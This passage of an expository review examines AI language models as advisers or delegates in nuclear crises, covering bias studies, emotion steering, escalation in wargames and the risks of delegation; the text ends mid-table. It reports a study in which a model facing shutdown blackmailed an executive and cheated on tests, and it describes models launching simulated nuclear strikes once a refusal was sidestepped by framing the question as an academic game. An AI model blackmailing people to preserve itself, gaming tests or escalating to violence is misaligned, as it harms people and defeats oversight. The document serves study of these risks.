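Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models that answered without a separate reasoning step. All six chose the safe option less often when the text described losses than when it described gains, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick showed the largest difference, choosing the safe option 84 percent of the time for gains and 5 percent for losses. Among 198 students, the difference was 19 points when they had read little or no extra information. That comparison is rough because the students saw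 different topics as gains and as losses, and always saw the gains first.

The researchers then let the models read short cards about the options, with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they may have made the safe option more attractive without making the models less sensitive to wording. A fuller briefing therefore does not reliably reduce an adviser's sensitivity to wording.

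Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering, did better in another study. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between simple gambles. The reasoning models almost always chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, and the wording and order of the options had little effect on their choices. Conversational models were more sensitive to framing than people were. Comparisons between related models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference between the two kinds of model.

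This is the best evidence that an AI system can lack a human bias, but maximising the average payoff is a poor rule when a single loss could be ruinous. The leading reasoning models also made very similar choices, with correlations above 0.8, which adds to the problem of advisers that share errors.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 management decisions and found no advantage for reasoning. Each question came in a neutral version and in one designed to trigger a particular bias. The models answered by choosing a numbered option, which gives a simple score:

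bias = (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

Kraishan's scores are positive when a model shifts in the direction people are expected to shift. If a trigger moves a model's average answer from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-option scale, and people are expected to move the same way, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

The reasoning models' scores, ignoring sign, were only 0.03 larger than those of comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the scores either. This was a limited test of long deliberation, since GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per question even when allowed thousands.

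| Bias | What it does to people | Result in the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls their estimate towards it | Same direction as in people, and strong |
| Framing | Wording outcomes as gains or losses changes their choice | Reliably reversed |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | Leaned the opposite way |
| Escalation of commitment | They stick to a failing plan because they have invested in it | Leaned the opposite way |
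| Confirmation bias | They favour evidence for what they already believe | Leaned the opposite way |
| Availability | Events that come easily to mind seem more likely | No clear effect |

The study tested each bias with only five questions, so three of the reversals are tentative. The framing result also conflicts with Chandramouli and Gernand's, in which all six models shifted in the same direction as people. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, which suggests that a model's framing bias in one setting does not reliably predict its bias in another.

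Anchoring could matter in a crisis if the first report of casualties or missile numbers turned out to be wrong. Asking the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, though this result just missed statistical significance. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, but also a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the number.

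A model can calculate the answer to Ge and colleagues' gambles, but Kraishan's management questions require judgement. Deciding whether a rival is bluffing is more like answering the management questions, so better performance on gambles may not carry over.

Neither study tested overconfidence, the bias most often blamed for war. Payne's study offers only indirect evidence, because it measured errors in models' forecasts about the other side, not about their own chance of winning.

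### Telling models to be angry or afraid

A model can easily imitate emotion when instructed to. In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), pairs of models haggled over 350 consumer products. The researchers told each buyer and seller to act angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy, or assigned it no emotion. They did not assume that the models felt the emotions.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount when there was a deal |
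|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | none |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |

In half the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below any price the seller could accept, so walking away was correct. In the other half, the buyer could afford even the full retail price. Angry buyers almost always walked away anyway, although sellers lowered their prices faster for them. Fearful buyers got the biggest discounts, but they agreed so rarely that they may have held out for exceptional offers.

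The angry language models resemble the states in bargaining theory that fight even though there is a deal both would prefer. Their response to anger is also cruder than that of people, whose anger sometimes increased support for compromise in the Arab-Israeli experiments.

Angry language does not always lead to a breakdown. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 disputes between people with simulated disputes between models. In each, a buyer and a seller argued over a sports jersey bought for a sick nephew. By the paper's measure, GPT-4.1's language was about 1.6 times as angry as people's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 2.3 times as angry. But Claude almost never walked away from a dispute, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose language was less angry than Claude's, walked away from about half.

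People also varied more than the models in how much anger they expressed and how it rose and fell. In this study, the model that expressed the most anger was also the most willing to settle, so a rival could easily misjudge a model's intentions from the anger it expresses.

### Changing emotion inside a model

Researchers can also change how a model acts without telling it to play an emotion. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used these numbers to study Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then calculated a direction, or vector, for each one. For desperation, leaving out a later step that removed unrelated patterns, this was

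desperation vector = average numbers for the desperation stories − average for all the emotions

Adding some of this vector to the numbers while the model works, which is called steering, makes the model act more like a desperate person. Subtracting it has the opposite effect.

In one test, the model acted as a company's AI assistant and learned from emails that an executive planned to wipe it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72 percent of runs when steered slightly towards desperation and in none when steered slightly towards calm. In programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, changing the steering from strongly against desperation to strongly towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 percent.

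These results support the hope that calm reduces dangerous behaviour, but the effects of other emotions were less straightforward. Moderate anger increased blackmail, while intense anger reduced it because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness led to more blackmail and fewer moral reservations. The test was set in an office, not a war, but it gives some support to the worry that removing an unpleasant emotion can also remove a restraint.

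Calm also made the model more likely to give in to users who were wrong, so a government that steered its AI adviser towards calm might get advice that was less reckless but more flattering.

Emotion can also affect a model without showing in what it writes. Steering the model towards desperation led it to cheat on a programming task, sometimes with no sign of distress in its text. Even without steering, the desperation vector became more active as the model repeatedly failed a test, and less active once it found a way to cheat. Officials who watched only for angry or frantic language would miss such changes.

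The emotion vectors seem to come largely from the human writing that developers first train a model on. Claude's later training made it gloomier and more reflective, and less spiteful or exuberant, but did not remove the underlying representations. A model's measured tone therefore comes partly from this later training and does not show that the model learned nothing from human anger.

Steering experiments need careful controls. Lin, Du and colleagues (*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, 2026) steered 23 small models towards emotions such as anger and fear in games of trust, bargaining and escalation. When the models reasoned before answering, their choices moved by an average of 13 to 39 percent of the available range, depending on the model. But steering in a random direction moved their choices about as far, so much of the change probably came from disturbing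 the models rather than from emotion.

Emotion had more effect on the direction of the change, though not consistently. In the ultimatum game, several models shifted as people would when deciding whether to accept an offer. In the escalation game, where bidders can keep raising to avoid losing what they have already bid, the models showed almost no average shift in the human direction. Most models were more sensitive to both emotional and random steering when they reasoned before deciding.

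Random disturbance is less likely to explain Sofroniew and colleagues' main results, because desperation and calm changed behaviour in opposite directions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, also found that strengthening an emotion does not always strengthen its effect. The effects could build up over tasks with several steps, which is a concern for any AI delegate that handles a long crisis.

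### Acting angry and feeling angry

These experiments don't settle whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person, and make no claim about whether the model feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even this resemblance is incomplete, because an emotion in animals and people reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's emotion representations change its output without that wider reorganisation.

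*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a different objection. A model can represent fear that belongs to a user or a fictional character, much as a novelist can describe a frightened soldier. Showing that the representation affects behaviour does not prove that the fear is the model's own. Better evidence would be internal states that changed with what happened to the model itself and that its training text could not fully explain.

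Cohen argues that fear taught Khrushchev caution. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude's neural activity, only representations that changed with the text, so a model like Claude would probably not carry fear from one crisis into the next.

### Which human faults remain

An AI system removes some sources of human error, such as emotion caused by a sleepless night. The best reasoning models also seem largely free of framing effects when they choose between simple gambles.

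Language models have other human faults in a different form. Anchoring is the bias they most clearly share with people, although studies differ on how much reasoning reduces it. Anger and desperation can also change what a model does, but they depend on its instructions, its training and the text it is processing, so a government could introduce them by accident. A model prompted to be a firm and indignant negotiator may refuse every reasonable offer.

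Where a model's bias is the reverse of the human one, it needs a different correction. People often stick with a failing plan for too long, so a leader might reasonably discount a general's advice to continue an operation. If Kraishan's tentative result holds, a model may abandon a plan too readily, and the leader should be more sceptical when it advises giving up. Discounting the model's advice to continue, as the leader would a general's, would make the error worse.

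## Tests of what makes language models escalate

Researchers disagree about why language models escalate in simulated crises. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on Rivera and colleagues' simulations, as saying that AI almost seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that nobody really knows why. Some researchers blame the text models learn from. Others point to the later training that shapes models' answers, or to the goals and rules of the games. The cause matters because a government can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon but cannot easily replace the text the model learned from.

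### Published writing about nuclear war

Panda and Reddie argue that models escalate because of what they learn from writing about nuclear strategy. They offer this as a plausible explanation and did not test it. The best-known books on the subject explain how to make threats and show resolve, and surveys and wargames mostly examine situations in which leaders are already considering nuclear use. Strategists have published much less on how to accept defeat, or how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter rivals, while officials' private doubts rarely become public.

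Models do sometimes repeat what they learned instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. But a model that repeated the history of nuclear crises would never use nuclear weapons, because no leader has used them since 1945. Panda and Reddie's explanation therefore holds only if strategists' arguments influence models more than the historical record does.

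Published policy can also encourage restraint. Experts who closely read 136 answers from Jensen and colleagues' benchmark found that a quarter of the answers advising China cited its no-first-use nuclear policy. Every model advised states against building nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time, so if training text makes models hawkish, it does not do so on every nuclear question. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

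### Asking in Japanese

A model learns from different writing in each language, so changing the language of a prompt indirectly tests how training text influences the model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise Alpha, a nuclear-armed nation competing for a resource with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt described nine rounds of rising pressure and asked for one final move, from 0 (pass) to 10 (a nuclear launch that eliminated Beta). It told the model that Alpha's leaders expected it to "WIN" and did not mention civilians or ethics.

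The table shows how often four of the models launched, in English and then in Japanese, with 30 runs for each figure.

| | Alpha is losing | The sides are tied | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

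Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, using the scenario in which Alpha was already winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 percent, so the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. But the seemingly neutral instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, almost as large an effect as switching the reasoning to Japanese.

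In the same scenario, Sonnet used moral terms, such as references to civilian deaths, in 80 percent of its Japanese answers and 43 percent of its English ones. It launched in 1 of 13 runs when its English answers included such terms and in 11 of 17 when they did not. This doesn't prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasons and its decision together. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have influenced the models, but the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 written explanations.

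Another reason for caution is that Claude Opus translated the prompts, which may have contributed to the effect, although Gemini Pro showed it too. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. French reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 percent. In Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose escalation more often in a border dispute described in French than in disputes described in English, but still in only 6.4 percent of answers when the options involved losses.

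Research on political opinions provides stronger evidence that training text causes language effects. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. Answers in Portuguese shifted only about a seventh as much, so using a language other than English does not by itself explain the difference. The study measured sympathy for China and the United States, not willingness to use force.

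### Training for helpful and harmless answers

Payne suspects that further training, which rewards answers people rate as helpful and harmless, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint. In games without a deadline, it held back even when it recognised its rival was exploiting its caution. Payne argues that deadlines overcame much of this restraint but left some reluctance to cause total destruction. His hypothesis mainly explains why GPT-5.2 held back and why its restraint gave way, though Panda and Reddie describe it as an explanation of why models escalate.

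In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4 was much less violent than its base version, which supports the idea that further training can restrain a model. Touchent's experience suggests that this restraint can easily disappear. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the prompt presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. GPT-5.2 then launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every scenario and language, even when Alpha was already winning. This is evidence against Payne's suggestion that GPT-5.2 keeps some reluctance to cause total destruction, though the prompt never mentioned civilians and so gave the model little reason for reluctance.

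Comparing a base model with its further-trained version can help separate the effects of the training text from those of later training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) did this for seven families of models and traced their geopolitical bias to the later training. But switching from English to Chinese did not shift the further-trained models towards China significantly more than it shifted the base models, so the study does not show which stage of training produces the language effect. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for nuclear crises across several families.

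### Goals and rules

League and Dawson suggest that the games, rather than the models, may cause the escalation. In their border-dispute game, AI players led two states called Red and Blue. At first the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

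League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, and they had no assigned goal in the first two versions. League and Dawson do not know which difference explains why their early games were so much calmer than his. If the moves remained free-form in the final version, as their account implies, players can escalate without being given a list of violent options.

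Payne's games gave models strong reasons to escalate, because the side that took the more severe action gained territory. He also designated one state as the aggressor in every game, and some of its instructions included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". After a move at the level of tactical nuclear use or above, the other side de-escalated only 18 percent of the time. That figure partly reflects the rules, because a model that de-escalated while its rival pressed on would lose territory.

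Abstraction may have a similar effect. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) draws on Emery's hypothesis that abstract games encourage escalation because they hide the ethical costs of war. Touchent's prompt left those costs out, and four of the nine models launched almost every time.

However, models do not simply follow the incentives. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two models, 46 of 54 completed matches ended in a nuclear victory. Later versions of the rules were meant to make conventional conquest easier, but 78 percent of matches under them still ended in nuclear victories. The few victories by conquest took an average of 12.3 turns, compared with 18.9 for nuclear ones. Most models never won by conquest, which may be harder to carry out.

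The rules alone cannot explain escalation, because the same rules can also produce opposite results with different models. In one of Payne's scenarios, a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2's match against itself never went beyond nuclear signalling. In Touchent's tied scenario, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run and Opus in none.

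GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions but almost always launched in Touchent's study, so a fixed tendency in the model can't explain escalation either. Most likely, goals and rules determine what a model can gain by escalating, and its training affects how readily it escalates for that gain.

### Crisis questions without an opponent

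Jensen and colleagues' benchmark tests models without a contest. Its 151 scenarios cover nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

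These rates are not comparable with the 95 percent from Payne's tournament, because that figure counts whole games instead of single answers and excludes nuclear threats milder than a threat to destroy cities. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of Payne's study, reports that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11 percent of its moves. That rate is not fairly comparable with the benchmark's rate of nuclear use either, because the benchmark's questions do not reward choosing the more forceful option.

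The benchmark is more useful for measuring the effect of changing one detail. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The added sentences did not tell the models to win, so they do not test League and Dawson's explanation.

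Changing which state the model advised had a larger effect, as the gap between North Korea and the United States showed. Every model except Claude chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan. An earlier benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues covered more than nuclear policy. In that benchmark, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). A model's apparent bias towards a country can therefore depend on the kind of question it is asked.

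Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their list of options affected the results by repeating a small sample of questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all subjects, models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. Most resembled an option already on the list. Of those that clearly departed from the model's usual answer, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. A fixed list may therefore hide some moderate answers, but the sample is too small to show that lists cause escalation.

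### Different advice from the same briefing

Some models in the benchmark were much less consistent than others. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed 25 percent of the time for DeepSeek and 72 percent for Gemini, compared with 43 percent overall. Inconsistent answers can make a model look more reliably hawkish than it is. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear threats and use, but 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A consistent model can also be hawkish, as Gemini was both the most consistent and the most likely to choose nuclear use.

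Free-form answers were unstable in older models too. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models, all since superseded, for advice on the Taiwan Strait crisis from Lamparth and colleagues' wargame. They compared answers with a score based on similarity of meaning:

inconsistency = 1 − similarity

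The researchers scored how much texts differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning of a text produced 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference, and all five models exceeded 0.25 when they answered the same briefing repeatedly. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, one answer recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, while the other proposed spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences. Rewording the briefing without changing its meaning also changed the advice, even when the researchers turned off the usual randomness in the models' choice of words.

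This score doesn't measure escalation, and both GPT-4 answers also recommended diplomacy. But the finding gives another reason for caution about League and Dawson's results, since a few free-form games could differ considerably even with the same goal.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. In some versions, they lowered the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words. In others, they added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

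| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to write about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

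Asking the model to write about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation per game. The research summary had much less effect. If models escalated only because they had learned too little about avoiding escalation, one might expect the summary to help more, though a 50-word summary can hardly make up for a gap in training.

Lower temperature probably helped because this model's most likely choices were relatively restrained and the violent actions were among its less likely ones. If a model's most likely choice were to attack, lowering the temperature would make an attack more likely.

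Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. It comes from one small model in a scenario that began without a conflict. Even with the de-escalation instruction, the average score reached 6.5 on the final day, compared with 11.1 without it. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so some of the restraint may have meant giving up interests that a government would want to defend.

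Because models are sensitive to instructions, a government can make one more restrained or remove that restraint. League and Dawson saw nuclear use after they gave one side a more ambitious objective, and Touchent told the model to win and gave it no reason to spare Beta. People respond to instructions too. In the Taiwan games, players with a narrow military role recommended nuclear strikes. But an official can change a model's instructions privately and get a different recommendation within seconds. A safety test is therefore informative only if it uses the same instructions, documents and settings that the government will use. Jensen and colleagues likewise recommend testing each complete system independently.

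### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of a model and one scenario, while varying two things: whether players set their own goals or receive them, and whether they describe their moves freely or choose from a list. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. It would test their own explanation, but the others require additional comparisons:

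| Comparison | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Players set their own goals, or the game tells one side to win | Goals: more nuclear use when one side must win |
| Players describe their moves, or choose from a list | Format: more nuclear use with a list |
| A base model, or the same model after training for helpful and harmless answers | Further training: less nuclear use after it |
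| Extra training on writing about ending wars, or on the same amount of unrelated text | Training text: less nuclear use after reading about ending wars |

Researchers would need to test all four combinations of goal and format. A list of options might make no difference to players who set their own goals, but greatly increase nuclear use among players told to win. Researchers could miss this if they changed only one factor at a time.

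The number of runs also matters. Suppose that an assigned goal raises nuclear use from 20 to 40 percent of games. With n games of each kind, the standard error of the measured difference, which indicates how far it typically strays from the true one, is

√(0.2 × 0.8/n + 0.4 × 0.6/n)

With five games of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 28 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. With 100 of each, it falls to about 6 points, small enough to detect a 20-point difference reliably.

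The game would also have to leave out accidents that only escalate the crisis and allow a negotiated settlement, so that backing down could sometimes lead to a better outcome. People who did not know which version they were reading should rate the severity of the free-form moves. Base models are harder to test because they tend to continue a text instead of following instructions, so they may need a different prompt from their further-trained versions.

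League and Dawson compare running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. The result becomes more precise but stays wrong. Repeating the experiment with several models would show how much the explanation varies between them. Some variation seems likely, given how differently GPT-5.2 and Opus responded to Touchent's prompt.

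## New errors an AI delegate could introduce

An AI delegate could also make errors that have little to do with human bias. Critics of delegation describe seven sources of error: moves whose intent a rival cannot read, speed, faults shared by every copy of a model, false information, situations without precedent, badly stated aims, and human checkers who miss mistakes. The evidence on unclear intent and human checking comes from experiments with people, while the evidence on shared faults, unprecedented situations and badly stated aims comes from tests of language models. For speed and false information, critics have only arguments about how a delegate would behave in a crisis.

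### Moves a rival cannot interpret

When a patrol ship opens fire, the other side has to guess whether the government ordered it, a local officer chose to do it, or something malfunctioned. If an AI delegate is in charge, the shot may come from the leader's instructions, the delegate's own choice within those instructions, or a fault. The right reply differs in each case, because a threat may deter a leader but cannot prevent a software fault.

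*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports survey experiments in which American national security experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. This differs from Schnakenberg and Wayne's model of anger, in which the chance of a fault should make a rival more forgiving. The experts may have blamed the rival for relying on such a weapon. However, they were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

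CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two wargames from early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The researchers randomly divided the players into a group that knew how far Purple relied on AI and a group that did not. Purple's scripted moves escalated from the dispute to limited strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks.

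The two groups chose similar strategies at first, targeted similar parts of Purple's military network and saw a similar risk of nuclear escalation. The one statistically significant difference came in the last round, when players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose a stronger conventional response. They hoped this would end the fighting and make up for what they didn't know.

Both groups faced a rival that used AI, so the design can't support CSIS's conclusion that these results count against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The games also had too few players to reliably detect moderate differences, and one significant result among several comparisons may be due to chance.

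Some players worried that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake extra reconnaissance for preparations to attack, but they generally favoured sending it anyway and relied on diplomats to explain it. A government could likewise announce that its AI delegate had malfunctioned. It would probably have to make the announcement itself, since the models in Payne's tournament never admitted an accident to a rival.

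### Speed

If each government needs three hours to answer the other, eight moves take a day, which leaves time for a private meeting like the one between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin to interrupt them. The same eight moves take four minutes if each government has an AI delegate that answers in 30 seconds. Some writers call an exchange this fast a "flash war". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns more cautiously that some uses of automation may leave less time for verification and political judgement.

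Second thoughts mattered in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and that Kennedy's advisers later dropped them. Fear of a rival's speed could also be dangerous. Some players in CSIS's game considered attacking Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis, and Purple could easily have mistaken such an attack for the start of a nuclear first strike.

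A government could require its AI delegate, however quickly it thinks, to wait an hour before any use of force, so that leaders have time to talk. This works only if waiting adds little risk. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes will want to shorten the pause, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons may cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten, according to AI Frontiers.

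### One fault in every copy

Suppose 20 officers guard separate stretches of a border, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a certain exercise for an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

If 20 officers each have an independent 5 percent chance of firing by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent, but the chance that ten or more do is only about one in 90 million. If 20 copies of one model that always judge alike replace the officers, and the model has the same 5 percent chance of error, there is a 95 percent chance that none fires by mistake and a 5 percent chance that all do. The copies are safer if a single shot could start a war, but more dangerous if the country could contain one local clash but not 20 at once.

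Real copies fall in between because language models are inconsistent, but repeated runs do not remove a bias that the copies share. League and Dawson argue that finding that bias requires comparing the model with something outside it, such as human players, historical cases or the mathematical solution of a game, though they admit that none of these fully solves the problem.

A government could also consult a different model. When Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their answers about nuclear escalation, but none differed significantly on whether a state should build nuclear weapons. A second model is therefore more likely to give a different answer during a crisis than in a debate about acquiring nuclear weapons, though the difference would not show which model is wrong.

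### False information

An AI delegate depends on the reports it receives, and a rival has a strong incentive to tamper with them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced AI systems. AI Frontiers describes recent Chinese military wargames that prepare for battles in which each side's AI distorts the other's picture of events.

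Missing information can mislead a delegate too. Some of CSIS's players feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old data and giving worse advice. An attack meant to weaken the rival could then make it more erratic.

If an adversary obtained a copy of an AI delegate, it could practise deceiving the copy any number of times, which it cannot do with a president. People are also easy to deceive. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online. A delegate could check a suspicious report against thousands of others faster than a minister could read it.

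### Situations without precedent

In League and Dawson's wargames, the French invasion of Russia never varied, which is the clearest example of a model reciting history. They connect this to a finding by scholars at MIT and Boston University that language models do worse when the conditions of a familiar task change. League and Dawson expect more detailed information about the current situation to reduce recitation, but have not tested this.

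Every nuclear crisis is unusual, and AI Frontiers adds that data from one war can be a poor guide to the next, as data from counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan is for today's conflicts. CSIS's players saw an advantage in training a system on the past, because it would treat war as rare and would not mistake extra reconnaissance for an imminent attack. That would have helped with Petrov's false alarm, but expecting war to be rare would also make the system slow to recognise a real attack.

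Officials also rely on precedent, as American analysts did when they misjudged Khrushchev in September 1962, but people can notice that a case is new and say so. Researchers do not yet know when a language model stops reasoning and starts repeating memorized material. League and Dawson propose testing this with historical scenarios that depart increasingly from the record.

### Aims that leave something out

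A delegate can also do harm by following its instructions exactly. Suppose a government tells it to keep control of an island. One plan has a 90 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. A more cautious plan has an 85 percent chance of success and a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war. A delegate that considers only the island chooses the riskier plan. If its instructions valued the island at 1 and nuclear war at −100, the plans would be worth

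risky plan: 0.90 − 5.0 = −4.1

cautious plan: 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75

A minister would choose the cautious plan even if nobody mentioned nuclear war. A language model might too, since its training data includes a great deal about what such wars would do. But it would be unwise to rely on a model to supply limits that its instructions leave out, because League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons only after one side received a more ambitious goal.

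The obvious remedy is better instructions, but to write them, a government must decide beforehand how much risk the island is worth. Leaders often avoid stating that limit, partly because a rival that found out would know how far it could push.

### People who check the machine

Governments usually propose to catch a delegate's errors by having a person approve its decisions. But that person can rely on the machine more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice when it deserves trust (algorithm aversion).

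People have died both when operators relied too heavily on automated systems and when they rejected correct output. In 2003 Patriot air defence systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people, partly because operators favoured the automated settings as standard practice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

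Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants viewed ten pictures of aircraft with some features obscured, and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, how much testing and training it was said to have had, and whether its recommendation was correct.

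Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, about 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people trust it more than extensive familiarity does. People who had failed every practice round changed their answer more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

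These figures measure reliance, not error, because the advice was sometimes correct. Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly by giving the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
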